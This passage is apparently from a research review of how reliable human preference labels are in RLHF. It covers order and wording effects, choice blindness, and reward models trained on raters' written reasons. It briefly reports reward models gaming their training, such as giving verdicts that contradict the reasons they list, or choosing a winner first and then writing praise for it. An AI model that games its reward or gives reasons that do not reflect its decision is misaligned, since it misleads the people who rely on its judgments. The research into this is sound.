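A more serious objection is that existing statistical methods can already handle noisy answers. The researchers partly agree. They say that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a measurable weak preference and developers can reasonably train on it. But they object to treating non-attitudes and wording effects the same way. Their case is convincing for wording effects, because if a phrase pushes everyone towards the same answer, collecting more labels only makes the mistake look more certain. The argument is weaker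 for non-attitudes in pairwise data, because when nobody has a preference between two answers, choices should split about evenly and the Bradley-Terry model will give the answers roughly equal scores. Collecting these labels wastes money, and it adds noise when each pair gets only one label, but it doesn't systematically favour the wrong answer.

They also argue that human judgments will remain important in safety training, personalization and evaluation even as automatic feedback spreads. But they concede that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in real preference datasets, or whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They expect many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, to reflect stable preferences.

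### What the label is supposed to record

How much instability matters also depends on why a developer collects raters' judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for those judgments. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, raters provide information about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system should behave.

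Developers have used more than one of these. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it selected raters partly by how well they agreed with those researchers. For its HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as treating their judgments as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer specify which groups of people should determine a system's verdicts, and in what proportions.

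Coyne mainly discusses disagreement between raters, and does not apply the distinction to choice blindness or to raters who contradict themselves. Extending it to these cases suggests that the same instability could be harmless for one purpose and damaging for another.

Under the extension model, a rater doesn't need a preference of their own. If company policy requires a neutral tone, a rater with no feelings about tone can still label correctly, and the designers can check the labels against their own answers. A rater who labels inconsistently is misapplying the standard. The problem would be deeper if the designers also changed their minds from one day to the next, because there would be no fixed standard to apply.

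When raters judge a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, inconsistency makes each label less reliable, but adding raters can help. If three raters each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. This works only if their errors are independent, so adding raters won't correct a mistake that the layout or wording leads them all to make.

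When the aim is to measure what a community prefers, random inconsistency doesn't average out so neatly. Suppose 70% of people really prefer answer A, but every choice has a 20% chance of coming out the wrong way. The expected share of labels for A is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

Collecting more labels would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 70%. The majority still favours A, but the reward model would learn a narrower gap than exists. To correct for this, a developer would need to know how often people reverse themselves.

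Under the authority model, a label is more like a vote. A vote counts even if the voter might have chosen differently a week later, so some instability is acceptable. But if a small change in wording reliably changes the result, the person who wrote the question has made part of the decision. Accurate records also matter most under this model. Other evidence may correct a wrong label about a medication dose, but a vote that the software has reversed no longer represents the person who cast it, whether or not they notice.

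## How order, layout and wording shift which answer is chosen

Order, layout and wording can influence which answer a rater picks, whereas choice blindness arises after the pick. If a rater picks an answer partly because it came second, showing them the stored label and asking for corrections wouldn't help, because the label correctly records what they picked.

Raters are unlikely to report that order, layout or wording influenced them, since people often don't know what swayed them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The stockings were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied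 that it could have mattered.

### Which answer comes second

For the dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia had three to five raters compare each pair of answers. The researchers combined the three most similar judgments into one verdict. The second answer won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, which favoured the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Stronger preferences favoured the second in 23.1% and the first in 21.7%.

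That pattern would make sense if the second answer was fresher in raters' minds and this tipped some close decisions. But stronger models may also have written more of the second answers, as Wang and colleagues point out. Raters also scored the second answer as more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and less helpful in 33.9%. Those scores don't show which explanation is right, because raters gave them while looking at both answers, so position could have affected the scores too.

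Separating the effect of position from that of quality requires raters to score each answer without seeing the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people score 720 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset this way and compare the answers directly at a different time. In the direct comparisons, raters chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the first answers also scored better on their own, with 23% receiving the top mark against 16% of the second answers. The researchers conclude that the first answers were simply better, though these figures don't rule out a small order effect.

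A more direct test is to show raters the same pair in both orders. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did this in *PARIKSHA*, where raters in India compared answers from 30 models in ten languages. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the order reversed, and on average over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Order therefore decided few of these verdicts, and some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

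Individual raters may have been less consistent than that figure suggests, because each verdict was a majority vote of three. If every rater had an 86% chance of picking a pair's usual winner, two majority votes on the same pair would agree about 90% of the time, but a single rater judging the pair twice would make the same choice only 76% of the time. Many of the comparisons would also have been easy, because some of the models wrote poor answers in these languages.

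Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, merged three existing datasets into a collection of 27,734 pairs and randomly assigned the positions of the answers after people had made their choices. The preferred answer came second almost exactly half the time, as it would have however strongly order had affected the original raters. The split is useful only as a baseline for the AI judges in the study, which were shown the answers in the new order.

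The clearest evidence of an order effect comes from answers presented one after the other. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 100. They balanced which answer came first, so the better answers weren't concentrated in second place. People still rated the second answer an estimated 2.6 points higher, and the effect was similar for reading and listening. Developers often put written answers side by side to reduce this problem, but listeners can only hear one answer at a time. A 2.6-point difference could decide a close comparison but would rarely overturn a clear preference.

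### What shuffling the answers can fix

The usual protection is to decide at random which answer comes first. To see how well this works, suppose the whole imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference were an order effect. Leaving out the even results, the second answer won 41.6 of every 78.1 decided tasks, or 53.3%. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

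$$\log\left(\frac{0.533}{0.467}\right) \approx 0.13$$

An even split would give zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the gap between their scores, so coming second is worth the same as 0.13 extra points:

$$P(\text{second over first}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_{\text{second}} - r_{\text{first}} + 0.13))}$$

If two answers' scores differed by 1, raters would pick the better one 73.1% of the time without an order effect. With the effect, they would pick it 75.6% of the time when it came second and 70.5% when it came first. If each order occurred equally often, the average would be 73.0%, and a reward model would learn a gap of 0.996 instead of 1. For two equally good answers, the effects would cancel exactly. Position would still change some individual labels, but this would add noise without favouring either answer. But a company that always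 showed its new model's answer second would overestimate that model's score by 0.13 points.

The cancellation is slightly imperfect because the probability curve flattens towards its ends. The error is much larger when the order effect is large. If the true gap were 1 point and coming second added 2 points, raters would pick the better answer 95% of the time when it came second and 27% when it came first. The average, 61%, would imply a gap of only 0.45.

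A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few pairs. Suppose raters have firm views on 80% of pairs, favoring the first answer in half of them and the second in the other half, and have no preference on the remaining 20%. For the second answer to win 53.3% of all pairs, it would have to win about two-thirds of those on which raters had no preference.

Shuffling which side of the screen each answer appears on does not remove a bias towards a feature of the answers themselves. Suppose the instructions on every screen lead raters to favour the more detailed answer, adding 0.5 to its log-odds of being chosen. If two answers were otherwise equal, raters would choose the more detailed one 62% of the time, whichever side it was on. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score it 0.5 higher.

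Length also affects which answer is chosen. Watts and colleagues found that raters slightly favoured longer answers, and that this preference grew with the difference in length, up to about 100 words. Position has nothing to do with quality, so an order effect is always an error, but a longer answer may be better because it contains more. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether raters valued the content or were merely impressed by the length.

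### How the question is worded

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change the standard people use to choose. They used a simple game instead of text. Participants learned how a delivery vehicle gains and loses points as it moves around a grid, then chose between pairs of short routes. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could try to change how people used the rules to choose without changing the rules themselves.

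A person can judge a route by its partial return, which is the points it collects, or by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may have a high partial return but also high regret.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed each route's partial return or regret without telling people to use it. With about 40 people in each group, people's choices shifted significantly towards whichever measure they saw. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers for real tasks wouldn't need raters.

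In another experiment, the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret, and again both groups moved towards the standard they had learned. When other participants received the same training and then judged routes in a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained participants were also close to the regret standard already, which left less room for improvement.

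The third intervention changed only the question. Control groups saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups of nine or ten people saw a more pointed version. Some played a variant of the game in which tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. In this variant, the researchers also tried to encourage a third standard, the change in expected return, which counts both the points collected and the points the vehicle can expect to earn from where it ends up.

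| Game | Question | Intended standard | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but statistically significant |
| Predictable | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| Random tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| Random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | Not significant, but a significant shift towards regret |

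The results may look firmer than they are because the statistical tests compared individual choices, and each group's choices came from at most ten people. Even so, in the predictable game, reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often, provided the algorithm assumed the matching standard. People trained in partial return followed that standard more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

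Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models involves single replies, where the differences between these standards largely disappear. Their results therefore don't show how far rewording a question would shift choices between two chatbot answers. Still, the unintended shift towards regret suggests that developers can't predict a question's effect just by reading it. They would need to test different wordings on comparable groups of raters.

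### What raters believe about the system

What raters learn before they start can also affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of simulated videos of a self-driving car. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. Before comparing them, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

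People who saw the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who saw the good driving. The researchers class the difference as small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the chance that the crash viewer preferred caution more strongly would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video.

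Of the 259 people who took part, the final analysis included 46 in each group and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The researchers used this filter to exclude careless responses, but the videos might have changed which answers people felt sure about. If so, the filter could account for some of the difference.

This kind of influence isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who has seen the car crash has good reason to prefer caution, because a car that imitates the faster route imperfectly could crash again. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should have accurate beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. In a simulation with artificial raters, they found that training generally worked best when the rater's belief matched the system's real ability. They recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's current behaviour, and warn that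 selecting flattering examples would amount to manipulation. Their experiment with people didn't involve text, but a rater who thinks a chatbot often invents sources might prefer its more guarded answers.

### Scores, choices and ties

Developers also have to decide whether to ask for scores or a direct choice. The earlier comparison in *Peering Through Preferences* used separate groups for the two formats, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people do both. People's preferences matched across the two formats in 60% of cases. Only 12% were reversals, in which someone scored one answer higher but chose the other. In the remaining 28%, the person expressed a preference in one format but not the other.

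For comparison, when two different people chose directly between the same answers, they agreed exactly 59% of the time and picked opposite winners 19% of the time. Changing the format reduced exact agreement about as much as changing the rater, but produced fewer reversals. Some of the reversals between formats were probably ordinary inconsistency, but nobody repeated the task in the same format, so their share is unknown. The researchers found no evidence that direct choices were more reliable than scores, which is the usual reason developers prefer them.

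Those raters could say they had no preference, and did so in 20% of direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues removed that option to make raters commit to a choice and look harder at small differences, although raters could still declare both answers invalid. Their results give this approach some support. When two answers had the same overall helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so forcing a choice may reveal real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

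But position can influence a forced choice most when the two answers are nearly equal. In 22% of tasks, the raters' forced choices averaged out to no clear preference, and the researchers left those tasks out of training. They could identify these tasks only because several people had judged each pair.

Allowing ties doesn't have to waste data, because the training formula can count a tie as half a vote for each answer. Raters also don't always choose a tie when they might be expected to. In *PARIKSHA*, human raters still picked a winner 53% of the time when both answers had been judged by human raters to contain made-up information. Some may have been choosing the less misleading answer, which is a reasonable preference.

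### Reading and listening

Broukhim and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them. A synthetic voice read out the answers that other participants saw as text, and about nine people rated each version. The readers and the listeners favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, which is about what chance would produce.

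Listening can't explain all of this disagreement, because two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some close pairs. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with larger differences in score. But a separate analysis that accounted for variation between raters and prompts still found that the format changed preferences, in different directions for different prompts. Readers and listeners disagreed on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of prompts that stood on their own.

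Longer answers received higher scores in both text and audio, but the effect was about 40% stronger in text. Readers could see an answer's length at once and skim it, while listeners had to hear each answer in full at least once. When they chose a winner, readers scored the two answers an average of 42 points apart, compared with 28 for listeners. A cut-off chosen for written answers could therefore misclassify many listeners' preferences as ties.

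These differences matter because developers often convert text datasets into speech and reuse the preference labels. A label that accurately records what someone preferred to read may poorly predict what they would prefer to hear.

### Preference collection as a survey

Survey researchers have long known that the order and wording of questions affect the answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that developers should hold RLHF to standards similar to those of survey research, since it also elicits, filters and combines people's judgments. They find that current practice falls short in several ways, including how developers define the population that raters represent and whether the questions measure what they are meant to. Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, also compares labelling tasks to surveys and emphasises that the design of the instrument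 affects the data.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also object that developers filter out or collapse disagreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between raters, corrected for chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the most similar judgments and removed tasks with wide disagreement or no clear winner. The remaining labels may be better for training, but the higher figure doesn't measure how much the raters agreed before filtering.

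The comparison with surveys is limited because a survey researcher tries not to tell people what to answer, whereas a company that wants raters to apply its own policy has to explain that policy. In Coyne's terms, those raters are extending the designers' judgment, so they need detailed instructions. D'Alonzo and colleagues allow for this by describing RLHF as content moderation as well as survey research, because it determines what a system may produce. On that view, the instructions are rules that affect the public, so people outside the company have a reason to read them.

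Developers have published some details of how they collect preference data. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes where the company found its contractors and how it screened them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper on whose values such training reflects, quotes an early OpenAI instruction sheet that told raters to rank answers from best to worst and allowed ties. Nvidia published the full set of response options for HelpSteer2-Preference, along with guidelines and examples.

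*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called on developers to report their quality checks and how consistently raters agreed. Three years later, D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and judged that they disclosed too little for outsiders to evaluate how the company's systems handle differing values. Anyone checking for the effects of order or wording would need the exact question, the response options and the position of each answer, none of which appear in a file that lists only the chosen and rejected answers.

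## Written justifications as evidence and as training data

A file that lists only the chosen and rejected answers doesn't show why the rater preferred one. Some developers therefore ask raters to explain their choices in writing. This may make raters read more carefully. Reviewers can compare an explanation with its label, and researchers can read thousands of explanations to learn what raters valued. Developers can also use the explanations to train a reward model to write out reasons before it gives a judgment.

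### Motives and merits

A rater who writes "I chose this one because it gives a clear list of steps" makes two claims. The claim about motive is that the list led them to choose the answer. The claim about merit is that the answer has a clear list of steps and is better for it. Anyone can check most of the claim about merit by reading the answer, but they can't check the claim about motive this way.

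One of Wu's swap trials used the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", and the participant picked a reply about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun. The participant didn't object, and praised its "specific and accurate information" about that brightness. The praise can't explain their choice, because they had rejected that reply, though it is half right as a claim about the reply's merit. The reply does give specific detail, and Venus really is that bright, but the reply confuses Lucifer with the planet.

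Choice blindness casts doubt directly on raters' claims about why they chose an answer, since people sincerely explain choices they never made. A claim about an answer's merits can still be true if the rater noticed them only after choosing. But it can mislead if the rater went looking for something good to say about whichever answer was recorded as their choice. Almost any answer has some merit, so the rater will usually find one even in the worse answer. The claim may then be true but still imply that this merit was enough to decide the comparison.

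The developer's goal determines which claim matters. Raters who, in Coyne's terms, extend the designers' own standards mainly need to identify real merits and faults. If the goal is to learn what a community values, the raters' motives matter more, because a real merit that didn't influence anyone's choice is poor evidence of anyone's values.

### Using reasons to check raters and labels

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on written reasons for quality control in *PrivacyAlign*. They had 599 people compare messages that AI agents had drafted for a user, such as an email to a logistics officer. Raters marked whether each message leaked private information or left out something useful, then chose the better one. The software required an explanation of at least 12 words, plus at least six words for each leak or omission. It also warned raters about apparent contradictions, such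 as preferring the only message they had marked as leaking.

A language model then scored how specific each explanation was, identified which message it supported, and listed any claims that conflicted with the boxes the rater had ticked or with the text of the messages. The researchers reviewed raters whose explanations often failed these checks and removed those whose work was poor.

Everyone in this project had to give reasons for their labels, so the project can't show whether the requirement made people more careful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that asking for reasons encourages careful evaluation in the Alibaba Qwen team's paper *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, but they didn't test this either. The requirement could even distort choices if raters start to favour qualities that are easy to put into words.

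The privacy project also shows that giving raters more information can make their explanations more accurate about the messages but less reliable as evidence of why they made their original choices. After raters had committed to a choice and an explanation, they saw an AI-written summary of what each message contained and could revise both answers. The final explanation might therefore mention a leak that the rater had overlooked when choosing.

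An audit of this kind could catch some reversed labels. In Wu's experiment, 38% of the reasons given after unreported swaps described the reply the participant had originally picked. If the file had named the other reply as the winner, an auditor could have noticed that this reply lacked the praised details. The audit would therefore catch at most 38% of the unreported swaps. Simpler checks look less promising, since Wu found that reasons given after unreported swaps did not differ in length or timing from ordinary ones.

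If the software reverses a label, the rater's accurate explanation will contradict the recorded label and look made up. A project that treats every such mismatch as carelessness could remove reliable raters and keep the faulty labels. Reviewers should check the log of the original click before judging the rater.

### Reading a dataset through its reasons

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected nearly 25,000 usable written justifications, averaging about 100 words. They took one justification for each of about 6,600 response pairs and used a language model to classify what it discussed. The model classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% length, but only 5.9% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness.

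The Nvidia researchers credit their guidelines, which told raters to put instruction-following and correctness ahead of formatting and clarity. They may be right, but raters who have read a list of approved criteria also know what a good justification looks like, and may write one regardless of what influenced their choice. As with the shoppers and the stockings, counting the reasons people give can't rule out an influence they don't notice. To test for one, researchers could rewrite some answers in a friendlier tone, keep the content the same, and see whether raters choose those answers more often.

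Although raters had to pick a winner, some wrote in their justifications that the answers were equal, which is unusually good evidence that their labels didn't reflect a preference. These justifications were among the 7.6% that never stated which answer was better. The researchers left that whole group out of the training data because they wanted a standard format.

### Training a model to write reasons

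The same project tested whether justifications make better training data than bare verdicts. The researchers trained versions of one large language model to compare two answers, varying what each version had to write. They measured how often each version picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
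|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then the verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| One sentence giving the verdict, often with a brief reason | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| The verdict alone | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

Overall, the verdict alone worked best. The researchers suspect that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by imitating people's explanations. But full justifications did best on the hard chat questions, which the researchers consider closest to their training data. Most of the justifications' overall shortfall came from mathematics and programming.

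The gaps are also somewhat uncertain because the researchers saved several copies of each version during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. A difference of a point or two could partly reflect that selection. The researchers also warn that a larger dataset or more structured explanations might give a different result.

Using justifications from up to three raters per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1. This makes sense if the model was learning about the responses' merits, because different raters notice different ones. The gain would be harder to explain if justifications helped because they accurately recorded one person's motives.

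About 85% of the raters' justifications opened with the verdict, but the researchers moved it to the end in the training text. The model therefore learned to reason towards a conclusion from text that most raters had written to defend one they had already stated.

Models that write before judging can still have an advantage where taste matters. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length, with no grammatical or factual errors. Models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while models that generate text were about 30% more accurate. The accuracy of both kinds varied widely across genres. The study compared different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of writing reasons.

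### Rewarding a model for finding the same faults

The Qwen team rewarded models for making the same points as human raters, rather than training them to copy the explanations. The team started from HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset with written reasons. A language model split each set of reasons into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds 100 characters", dropped vague remarks and merged duplicates.

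A second language model compares this list with the reasons that the reward model gives. Each human point can match at most one of the model's reasons, so a single sweeping criticism can't earn credit for several points. A match scores between 0 and 1. Adding up the best set of matches and dividing by the number of human points gives a measure called rationale consistency:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{\text{total score of the best one-to-one matches}}{\text{number of human points}}$$

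The researchers average this over all the pairs. In one example, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared sets of advertising slogans with a 100-character limit. Both picked the answer that the human experts preferred. The experts had made four points, and o3 matched three, for a score of 75%. o3-mini matched none. It praised the emojis and a heading that described the slogans as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 40% across the whole dataset.

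For training, the Qwen team used a related score that also rewards a model for putting the matching reasons first:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the experts made four points and the model gives three reasons, of which the first and third match. Its score is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. The final reward multiplies this by the outcome score, which is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one:

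$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The model in this example would score 0.42 if it picked the right answer and nothing otherwise. A model that picked the right answer for three unrelated reasons would also score nothing.

The researchers compared this with training on the verdict alone, keeping the rest of the procedure the same, for models with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge correctly despite differences in style, the smaller model improved from 83.6 to 86.7 and the larger from 84.9 to 87.1. The gains were bigger on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning, where the smaller model improved from 70.0 to 79.1 and the larger from 75.7 to 82.0. A chatbot trained with the larger model as its reward model scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 with the verdict-only version.

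Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model often chose a winner first and then wrote praise for it. With the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared.

The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. This failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. It had learned to list the points that earned credit, but the reward did not require its verdict to follow from them.

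### What the gains prove

The Qwen experiment is good evidence that human reasons contain useful information that the verdict lacks, but it doesn't show that the reasons caused the raters' choices. The points came from several raters' comments on each pair, and a language model prepared them under instructions to keep only criticisms and ignore contradictory remarks. The resulting list therefore describes faults in the text better than it describes any one person's thinking. The experiment also doesn't show that people had to write the reasons, since the researchers didn't compare them with a list of faults written by an AI.

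Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained a reward model for images on explanations that could not have caused anyone's choice, because an AI wrote them afterwards. They told the AI which of two images a person had preferred and asked it to explain why. They then showed it the images and its explanation without the person's choice, and kept the explanation only if the AI picked the image the person had preferred. About 72% of the explanations passed. A smaller model learned from these to write explanations and judge images without first seeing the person's choice.

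This model was between 5 and 17 points more accurate on five sets of test questions than one trained on the same AI's judgments without the human choices. Some of that gain may come from the choices themselves, which the comparison model did not have. But the explanations were deliberately invented after the choices were made, and a model trained on them judged images well, so a reason can evidently be useful for training without being the cause of the choice it explains.

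The results from Tamber and colleagues are harder to interpret. They trained small AI agents with two kinds of reward. In the first, a language model scored new messages after being given human labels and explanations for the same task. In the second, a reward model trained only on labels scored the messages without any human comments. Agents trained with the first reward did better every time. The best of them wrote messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important 32.6% of the time, against 26.1% for its counterpart and 19.1% before training. But the explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the language model also had labels for the task it was scoring, including labels for omissions, which the researchers had left out of the reward model's training. To isolate the effect of the explanations, they would have to give the language model the same labels without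 the written text.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward models trained with and without human reasons. People compared 350 pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Every version of the reward model learned to predict the preferred route, and some also learned to predict the reasons. Some versions also had a smoothing penalty, which discourages extreme or rapidly changing scores and uses no human information. The researchers then trained robots with each version, weighting the learned reward at 0.1 or 0.2 alongside the ordinary reward for completing the task.

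| Reward model trained on | Robot succeeds, weight 0.1 | Robot succeeds, weight 0.2 | Preferred in blind comparisons, weight 0.1 | Preferred in blind comparisons, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

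Adding reasons to choices helped, but the smoothing penalty helped more on every measure in the table. Adding reasons to a model that already had the penalty raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. These differences are rough because they come from only 350 comparisons and three human judges. But they raise the possibility that predicting reasons helps partly by making the reward model steadier, and not only through the content of the reasons.

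A fairer test would train four reward models on the same labels, each with a different set of reasons. The first would get each rater's own reasons, the second a different rater's reasons for the same verdict, the third reasons from an AI that had been told the verdict, and the fourth reasons taken from unrelated pairs. If the raters' own reasons worked best, they would contain something the other sources lack. If the first three sets worked equally well, the benefit would come from the merits they describe. Any improvement from the unrelated reasons would have to be a side effect of training.

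Mistaken reasons can do more damage when they affect how much a choice counts. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used reasons this way in a driving simulator and report that doing so can make driving significantly safer, though it sometimes reduces performance. With typical weights, an ordinary preference sets a target probability of 0.75 for the chosen clip, and a preference based on safety sets it to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of about 1.1 meets the first target, but no finite gap meets the second. If a rater defended a reversed choice by citing safety, training would therefore push the scores much further in the wrong direction.

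### Whether filters remove confabulated reasons

Projects that train on written reasons usually filter out the vague ones. That wouldn't remove the explanation about Lucifer, which cites a specific detail that is in the reply. Wu's swap trials suggest that, among reasons attached to reversed labels, such a filter would increase the share based on the substituted reply. Removing the reasons that couldn't be traced to either reply would raise that share from 23% to 38%.

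Keeping only justifications whose details appear in the recorded winner would make the problem worse where labels are reversed. It would remove reasons based on the reply the participant actually picked and keep those that make the false label look correct. Few labels in an ordinary dataset are reversed, so the overall effect would be small.

Other common steps have similar weaknesses. The Qwen team's instructions allowed the language model to make vague remarks concrete by adding detail, but not to introduce new points. A rater's empty comment could therefore end up looking like careful observation. The consistency check in *RationalRewards* tests whether an explanation leads back to the recorded choice, so a persuasive defence of the wrong image would pass.

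The audit in *PrivacyAlign* is stricter in one respect, because it gives a low score to explanations that discuss only one of the two answers. The Lucifer explanation would probably fail for that reason, but Wu's participants could see only one reply while they wrote. A rater who could see both answers could compare them in detail and still defend whichever one was recorded as their choice, unless they noticed the mistake on rereading.

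Swap trials could measure how well a filter works, because the researcher knows which answer each person picked. Raters would compare answers with both on the screen as usual, but in a small share of trials, the request for a reason would name the answer they had rejected as the winner. People who didn't know which trials were swapped would sort the reasons by the answer they supported, and the filter would then process all the reasons without knowing which trials were swapped either. The researcher would mainly compare how often the filter kept specific reasons that defended a substituted answer with how often it kept equally specific reasons from ordinary trials. If it kept 80% of each, it would be filtering out vague reasons but not detecting confabulation.

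In Wu's experiment, participants gave a reason based on the substituted reply in about one swap trial in five. At that rate, collecting 200 such reasons would take around 950 swap trials, and the share that passed the filter would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The study would need more trials if seeing both answers helped raters notice the swaps. It should also include a group who name their criteria before choosing, since a reason that matches those criteria is less likely to have been invented to fit the record.

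## Whether a false record changes a rater's later choices

Raters often judge hundreds of pairs, so a false record could affect more than one label. Suppose a rater picks the shorter answer, sees the longer one presented as their choice and writes a defence of it. If that makes them favour longer answers for the rest of the session, the later labels will match their choices, so checking the software logs won't reveal the problem.

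Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967, gives one reason to expect a false record to change a rater's later choices. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* explains that, under this theory, people learn what they prefer by observing their own choices. A rater who believes they chose an answer would take that as evidence that they like it, and arguing for it might strengthen the inference. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel uncomfortable about choosing something they don't like, and come to like it more to remove the discomfort. Under both theories, preferences should move towards the recorded choice.

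### Choosing between the same faces again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, then asked them to choose between the same pairs of faces again, without swaps. In a second experiment, they tested whether simply looking at the rejected face for longer could explain the results. Twenty people went through the usual swaps, while another 20 held either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds without being misled about which it was.

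| Experiment | Same choice again after seeing the chosen face | Same choice again after seeing the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| First, with swaps | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Second, with swaps | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| Second, no deception | 88.3% | 78.3% |

The first row shows that participants nearly always repeated their choice when nobody interfered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had no preferences. Choice error predicts that participants will return to the original face after an undetected swap, and choice change predicts that they will switch to the substituted one. But they picked the original face 44% of the time and the substituted one 56% of the time.

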